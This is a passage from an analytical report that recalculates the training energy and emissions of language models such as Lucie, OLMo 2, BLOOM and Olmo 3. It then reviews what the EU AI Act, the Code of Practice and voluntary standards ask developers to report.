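Total emissions from the final runs grew little, partly because the earlier figure covers more than a dozen models from several generations, while Olmo 3 has only two sizes. Average emissions per final run grew much more than the totals in the table.

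### Recalculation: Lucie 7B and OLMo 2 7B

Lucie and OLMo 2 7B both have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on H100s. Lucie's reported footprint is less than half of OLMo 2 7B's, but training Lucie used more energy.

| Step | Lucie 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Lucie relative to OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported footprint (tCO2eq) | 21.1 | 52 | 0.4 |
| Without hardware manufacture (tCO2eq) | 11.3 | 52 | 0.2 |
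| Energy, with each study's own overhead (MWh) | 520 | 157 | 3.3 |
| Energy, with matched overhead (MWh) | 520 | 273 | 1.9 |
| Emissions at 0.385 kg/kWh (tCO2eq) | 200 | 105 | 1.9 |
| Energy per trillion tokens (MWh) | 226 | 68 | 3.3 |

Lucie's footprint is low because it was trained on the French grid. The Texas grid used for OLMo 2 7B emitted about 15 times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour, which more than offset that model's lower energy use. With the French grid factor used for Lucie, OLMo 2 7B's 273 MWh would have produced about 6 tonnes.

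About a third of the energy gap comes from differences in which equipment the totals include. Lucie's energy total includes everything in its part of the supercomputer, while OLMo 2's includes only the GPUs and the building's overhead. Adding the missing equipment raises OLMo 2's total by 116 MWh, compared with an original gap of 363 MWh.

The remaining gap comes mostly from computing time. Lucie used 574,564 GPU-hours. The GPU-hours for OLMo 2 7B aren't published, but its GPUs used about 131 MWh, not counting the building's overhead. At just over 600 watts per GPU, that is at most about 218,000 GPU-hours. Lucie therefore used at least 2.6 times as many GPU-hours on the same type of chip.

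The energy ratio is lower than the ratio of GPU-hours because Lucie's share works out to about 0.9 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, compared with about 1.25 for OLMo 2 after the adjustment. Lucie's figure may be too low because it is an average over all the partition's jobs, and the 1.74 factor may make OLMo 2's too high. If both models used the same energy per GPU-hour, the ratio would be at least 2.6 instead of 1.9.

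Lucie also had less text to process, with a training corpus of about 2.3 trillion tokens according to Léobet and colleagues, compared with about 4 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 7B. By these figures, Lucie's run did only about a fifth as much training per GPU-hour as OLMo 2's. Slow software or slow communication between chips could explain the gap. The hours may also include other work, or the model may have seen more tokens than the corpus figure suggests. Without a breakdown of the hours, it isn't possible to tell whether the run was inefficient or the reported figures cover different things.

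### Recalculation: BLOOM and Olmo 3 32B

The third comparison is about size. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives the operations each model needed:

- BLOOM: 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion = 3.9 × 10²³
- Olmo 3 32B: 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion = 11.5 × 10²³

Olmo 3 32B has less than a fifth of BLOOM's parameters, yet its pretraining needed about three times as many operations because it used 16 times as many tokens. *BLOOM* explains that the team originally planned to train on about 341 billion tokens, roughly the size of its dataset, but added 25 billion more because of new research on how much text large models need.

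The table covers only pretraining for Olmo 3 32B and uses measured power for BLOOM.

| | BLOOM | Olmo 3 32B | Olmo 3 32B relative to BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 176 | 32 | 0.18 |
| Tokens (trillions) | 0.366 | 6 | 16 |
| Operations (10²²) | 38.7 | 115 | 3.0 |
| GPU-hours (millions) | 1.08 (A100) | 1.05 (H100) | 0.97 |
| Energy (MWh) | 564 | 1,423 | 2.5 |
| Energy per billion parameters (MWh) | 3.2 | 44 | 14 |
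| Energy per trillion tokens (MWh) | 1,540 | 237 | 0.15 |
| Energy per 10²² operations (MWh) | 14.6 | 12.4 | 0.85 |

Olmo 3 32B used 14 times as much energy per parameter as BLOOM, but less than a sixth as much per token. Energy per parameter doesn't account for how long a model trained, and energy per token doesn't account for how much computing each token required. Energy per operation accounts for both, so it is the fairest of the three for comparing how efficiently two runs used electricity.

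The 15% improvement per operation is uncertain because BLOOM's overhead is based on a power test of its own cluster, while Olmo 3's is based on general factors. With Newkirk and colleagues' maximum of 7.8 kilowatts per H100 server and a PUE of 1.2, Olmo 3 32B would have used about 10.7 MWh per 10²² operations, 27% less than BLOOM. Counting only the GPUs gives 5.9 MWh for Olmo 3 32B and 11.2 MWh for BLOOM, a reduction of 47%, although BLOOM's figure uses rated power and is probably too high. Olmo 3 32B was more efficient in all three calculations, by 15% to 47%.

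### Efficiency and impact

A model's effect on the climate depends on its total emissions, which energy per operation doesn't measure. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B on twice as many tokens would roughly double its energy use and emissions but would leave its energy per operation unchanged.

The comparison with BLOOM shows how far the two can diverge. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B emitted 472 tonnes, about 15 times the 32 tonnes from BLOOM's electricity. Three factors multiply to give that ratio:

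- 3.0 for the additional operations
- 0.85 for the lower energy per operation
- 5.8 for the more carbon-intensive grid

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* found a similar pattern across a decade of models. The number of operations chips could perform for the same power grew exponentially, but models trained on the more efficient chips tended to use more energy in total. The researchers consider this consistent with a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes computing cheaper and encourages developers to use more of it. AI budgets rose over the same years, so the correlation doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth in energy use, only that the efficiency gains weren't large enough to reduce the total.

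Energy per operation also ignores how capable the finished model is. A better training method could produce an equally good model with half the operations and half the energy, and energy per operation would stay the same. Léobet and colleagues plan to compare Lucie with other models by benchmark performance as well as by tokens and operations. Benchmark performance is closer to what developers want from training, but the result would depend on the choice of benchmarks.

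### Gaps that recalculation can't close

When *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* used Epoch AI's database, only 15% of the models in it had both the training duration and the number of chips, which are needed to calculate GPU-hours. For the rest, an analyst has to guess the chips' speed, as *Carbontracker* did for GPT-3.

Gemma 2's 1,248 tonnes can't be converted reliably to energy because its training site and grid factor are unknown. Other Google training runs had grid factors of 0.056 to 0.545 kg per kilowatt-hour. Those factors would put Gemma 2's energy use between 2,300 and 22,000 MWh, which is too wide a range for a useful comparison.

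Sometimes the exact site makes little difference. The estimate for OLMo 2 7B uses the Texas cluster's PUE and grid factor for the whole run, but according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, part of the training took place in Iowa. If all of the training had taken place there, the total would still be about 51 tonnes, because the Iowa cluster's lower PUE would have offset the state's slightly higher carbon intensity.

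The totals for GPT-3, Llama 3.1 405B and Lucie leave out experiments run during development. Multiplying Llama 3.1 405B's reported 8,930 tonnes by 4 to 10, the rough range for recent language models, gives 36,000 to 89,000 tonnes. Some of that development would also have served the smaller models in the family. Calculating the true figure would require Meta's own records.

### Rough error ranges

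The ranges below are judgements based on the cases in this and earlier sections, not statistical intervals.

| Step | With good records | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the energy | 10% | A factor of 2 or more |
| Match the activities | Close to zero | A factor of 1.6 either way, and much more for a new kind of model |
| Match the overhead | 5% | 30% |
| Apply a common grid factor | None | None |
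| Estimate emissions on the actual grid | Up to 60% | A factor of 2 or more |
| Calculate the operations | 5% | Depends on the token count |

The 10% margin for energy assumes that someone measured the power of the same chips on similar work. Patterson and colleagues found that average power varied by 2–11% (one standard deviation) between models on the same type of chip. The 10% margin doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where rated power can be more than five times too high. Without GPU-hours, an error of a factor of two is realistic. Faiz and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 could achieve a chip efficiency 2.4 times what the actual run reached.

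The 30% for overhead is about the difference between the 1.74 used for Olmo 3 and the 1.36 calculated for Frontier. A common grid factor adds no error because it multiplies both energy figures equally. Actual emissions are harder to estimate, even when the site is known. For BLOOM, for example, Luccioni and colleagues used 57 grams per kilowatt-hour and Falk and colleagues used 90.

The operation count is fairly reliable for dense models with a published token count. Olmo 3 32B's mid-training and long-context stages would add only about 4% to the pretraining figure.

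Leaving out emissions from hardware manufacturing causes a small error at the US average grid factor. Published rates for these emissions range from about 5 to 58 grams per GPU-hour. Electricity emissions are about 480 grams an hour for an H100 that accounts for 1.25 kilowatt-hours of facility electricity, so including manufacturing would add 1–12%. On the French grid, it could more than double the total.

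If the errors in energy and overhead are independent, 10% and 30% combine to about 32% for one model and about 45% for the ratio between two. A difference between two recalculated totals therefore means little unless one is at least one and a half times the other. By that standard, Lucie and BLOOM used about the same amount of energy, and so did GPT-3 and Olmo 3 32B. Lucie probably used more energy than OLMo 2 7B, and Llama 3.1 405B used far more than any other model in the table. Ratios between the OLMo models are more reliable because both totals use the same 1.74 factor, so most of any error in it cancels.

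## What laws and standards ask developers to report

Much of the guesswork in recalculating training totals comes from details that developers didn't publish, such as GPU-hours, the training site or the power of the equipment around the chips. Laws and standards could require developers to report those details. They would also have to specify what developers count, so that two developers' figures are comparable.

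### The EU AI Act

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*). The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Free and open-source models are exempt unless they fall into the Act's "systemic risk" category, which depends partly on how much computing went into training. The exemption probably covers Lucie and Olmo 3, whose developers publish far more than the law requires.

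The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. It includes a Model Documentation Form, in which developers enter:

- the energy used for training, measured or estimated, in megawatt-hours and to at least two significant figures
- the method behind that figure, in about 100 words
- the number of training operations
- the length of training, in calendar days and in chip-days for each type of chip
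- the amount of training data, and how they generated any synthetic data

With these entries, officials could do some of the checks that outsiders now struggle with. Dividing energy by chip time gives the average power per chip, which shows roughly how much equipment the developer counted. Olmo 3's final runs would average about 1,310 watts per H100, nearly twice the chip's rating, so the energy figure must include power used by the servers and the building. But the form has no entry for the training site, the grid's carbon intensity or hardware manufacture, so officials couldn't convert the energy to tonnes of CO2eq without asking for more information.

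The public doesn't see the form. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request an entry only when a stated task requires it, and must keep trade secrets confidential. National authorities can obtain entries through the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model don't receive the energy figure. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing their entries but doesn't require it.

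### What counts as training energy

The figures might not be comparable even for officials, because the form doesn't define which activities or equipment count towards "energy used for training". A developer with the same pipeline as Olmo 3 could defend any of these entries:

| What the developer counts | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|
| Final runs, GPUs only | 933 |
| Final runs, GPUs and a PUE of 1.2 | 1,119 |
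| Final runs, all equipment | 1,947 |
| Final runs and data generation, all equipment | 3,980 |
| Final runs, data generation and development, all equipment | 12,300 |

The largest entry is 13 times the smallest, so asking for two significant figures does little to make entries comparable. The method description should show which version the developer chose, but officials would still need the missing amounts to put two entries on the same basis.

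The European Commission has defined training more precisely for another purpose. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training operations when deciding whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. Developers include the computing used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, so if they generate 100 samples and train on the best 10, they count all 100. They can leave out evaluations, the training of teacher models used in distillation, and experiments that only taught the researchers something. Their estimate of the total should be accurate to within 30%.

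These rules do not apply to energy. If developers applied them to energy, the pipeline in the table would come to 3,980 MWh with private synthetic data and 1,947 MWh with public data. A developer could therefore roughly halve its figure by publishing the data, without saving any electricity. Both figures would leave out development, which uses about two thirds of the project's energy.

### Missing figures and enforcement

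Developers can enter "N/A" for training energy if a computing or hardware provider hasn't given them information they need for an estimate, but they must state what kind of information is missing. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman that this option violates the Act and makes the reporting duty unenforceable. Few developers should need the option, because the Act accepts estimates, and anyone who knows which chips they used, and for how long, can make a rough estimate from the chips' rated power.

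The Commission held that it could only approve or reject the Code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked it to clarify this position and address the complaint about energy reporting. She closed the inquiry in October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) describes the outcome as encouragement, which is weaker than an order to change the Code.

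The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines may persuade more developers to fill in the form, but the entries won't be comparable without an official measuring method.

The Act allows the Commission to set such a method through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. As of December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have done so. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reported a consultation, open until 15 May, for a study that would also support a possible AI energy label. The study covers development as well as training and use, so an eventual method might count experiments.

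Separate EU rules cover data centres. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) applies to sites whose computing equipment draws more than 500 kilowatts, according to *EU launches energy and water assessment system for data centres* (Kitson, 2026). A rating for a whole site can't show how much of its electricity was used for one model. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports has also complained that EU rules keep individual sites' energy and water use secret, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026).

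### Voluntary standards

| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14040 and 14044, for life-cycle assessment | The steps of an assessment, and a rule that only negligible processes can be left out | Which activities make up training, and how to divide shared work |
| GHG Protocol corporate standard | Yearly emissions of a whole company | Any division of those emissions among models |
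| AFNOR SPEC 2314, the French "frugal AI" reference | Seven phases of an AI system's life and six environmental indicators | Which phases to assess, and how long the hardware lasts |
| SCI for AI, from the Green Software Foundation | A formula for emissions per unit of use | The boundary, and how much use to expect over the model's lifetime |

These choices can make two totals impossible to compare even when both follow the French standard. The standard's phases are data, design, training, validation, deployment, use and end of life. Léobet and colleagues assessed Lucie from data to validation and calculated three of the six indicators. They took their carbon accounting from a separate method for French research computing and chose the hardware lifetimes themselves. Their scope included the design phase, but their total leaves out earlier experiments. Mistral AI also followed the standard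 for Mistral Large 2, but its total includes use as well as training.

A company's yearly report under the GHG Protocol combines training with everything else the company does, and a run that continues past the end of the year would be split between two reports. The GHG Protocol's product standard and ISO 14067 are better suited to a single model, but Bashir and colleagues found no rule that settles which activities to include for AI training.

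SCI for AI gives emissions per unit of use, so readers can't work out the training total unless they also know the amount of use. For example, 500 tonnes of training emissions come to 0.5 grams per request over a billion requests, but 0.05 grams over ten billion. Figures differ further when they use different boundaries or units of use. Multiplying the ranges that Bashir and colleagues give for amount of use, boundary and unit shows that two defensible figures for the same model can differ by a factor of up to 250.

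ISO 14044 is stricter about public comparisons, requiring that the products do the same job to the same standard. Two models with equal parameter counts wouldn't meet this requirement if one were much more capable.

### Three tiers of reporting

For many physical products, industries have agreed on product category rules, which specify the life stages that every declaration must include. Bashir and colleagues want similar rules for AI training but think it is too early for a complete set, so they propose three tiers organised around their four boundary questions.

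| | Tier 1: reportable now | Tier 2: needs more data | Tier 3: needs agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Final training run | Experiments and data processing | How to divide a base model's emissions among its users |
| Power | All equipment, including idle power and cooling, for the final run | The same for every activity | How to divide a shared cluster's power among its users |
| Hardware | Public estimates | Detailed data for the actual equipment | A standard way to calculate manufacturing emissions |
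| Electricity | Yearly average for the local grid | Hourly data | Average or marginal intensity, and location-based or market-based counting |

Under Tier 1, BLOOM would come to about 50 tonnes and Olmo 3 to about 666, including a share of the hardware. These totals are much more comparable than the published 50.5 and 4,251 tonnes, although BLOOM's total still mixes rated and measured power. But Tier 1 leaves out most of the work behind some models. For Tucano 2, it would exclude the data generation that used 69% of the project's energy. Bashir and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to list every exclusion and estimate its size.

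Everyone who wrote the proposal works for Amazon, which sells cloud computing and develops its own models. They write that cloud customers can already get Tier 1 data from providers' emissions dashboards, including Amazon's. Figures from different providers would be comparable only if the dashboards used the same methods. But the proposal would also create work for Amazon, because it calls on cloud providers to give customers supply-chain emissions data for each computing job.

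### The Olmo 3 recommendations

Morrison and colleagues make four requests, three to developers and data centres and one to chip makers:

1. Report the costs of every stage, including data generation and post-training.
2. Report development, at least as a multiple of the final training cost.
3. Disclose the data centre's PUE, water use, cooling type and sources of electricity.
4. Publish the environmental impact of manufacturing GPUs.

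A stage-by-stage breakdown would help comparisons most, because readers could exclude any stage that another study left out. It would also have made clear what Meta's GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 include.

However, the requests don't cover the equipment around the GPUs, so a developer could meet them by reporting only GPU power and PUE. The full-system power in Tier 1 would include that equipment.

The development multiplier also needs a common definition. Morrison and colleagues suggest dividing the resources used in development by those used in the final training run, which gives 4.6 for Olmo 3 in GPU-hours. Bashir and colleagues divide the total for the whole project by the final run, which gives 5.6. Neither figure includes data generation. Without a stated definition, readers could mistake the difference between the two figures for extra experiments.

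### Trade secrets and effort

Developers of closed models have a reason to keep their energy use secret, because it reveals roughly how much computing a model needed. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about 12.4 MWh per 10²² operations. If the developer of a closed model disclosed 10,000 MWh for a run on similar chips, outsiders could estimate that the run used about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps to within a factor of two.

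Developers could reduce this risk by rounding their public energy figures. The EU form already takes a similar approach to the number of training operations, giving national authorities only the order of magnitude and the AI Office two significant figures. A development multiplier reveals even less about the size of the final run, but it shows how a company divides its computing between research and final training.

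The objection that reporting takes too much effort is weaker. Morrison and colleagues argue that such reporting is practical, citing their own accounting, which covers many stages and several versions of a model. Their example is convincing for GPU-hours, because computing clusters and cloud bills normally record them. Bashir and colleagues add that developers can total their experiments with the software they already use to track them.

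Power is harder to reconstruct afterwards. Even the Olmo 3 accounting used assumed values for data generation and for the generators in reinforcement learning. A large company may also run many experiments that serve several models, but it could report those once for the whole group.

### Models built on other models

Double counting is the hardest objection to answer, because better records alone can't resolve it. When thousands of companies build on one model, they need a rule for who reports its training. Bashir and colleagues considered the three approaches in ISO 14044 and found that none works well:

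- Dividing emissions by physical use requires knowing each company's share of all requests, which nobody can observe for an open model.
- Dividing them by revenue requires figures that companies won't disclose.
- Widening the boundary to avoid the division fails because the companies' products aren't substitutes for one another.

They suggest three alternatives. The original developer could report all the training emissions, leaving other companies to report only those from their own fine-tuning and use. It could instead publish an amount of emissions for each download or request, which other companies would add to their totals, but it would have to guess how much the model will be used. Or each company could report a share of the training emissions and explain its method, although the shares might not add up to the total.

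The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to making the original developer responsible for reporting a base model's emissions. A company that modifies a model and becomes its legal provider documents only the modification and names the original model. The Tucano 2 team similarly reported its own work but not Alibaba's training of the base models. This avoids double counting, but the base model's emissions go unreported if its developer publishes nothing. The AI Act's open-source exemption makes such gaps more likely, because open models are the easiest for other companies to build on.
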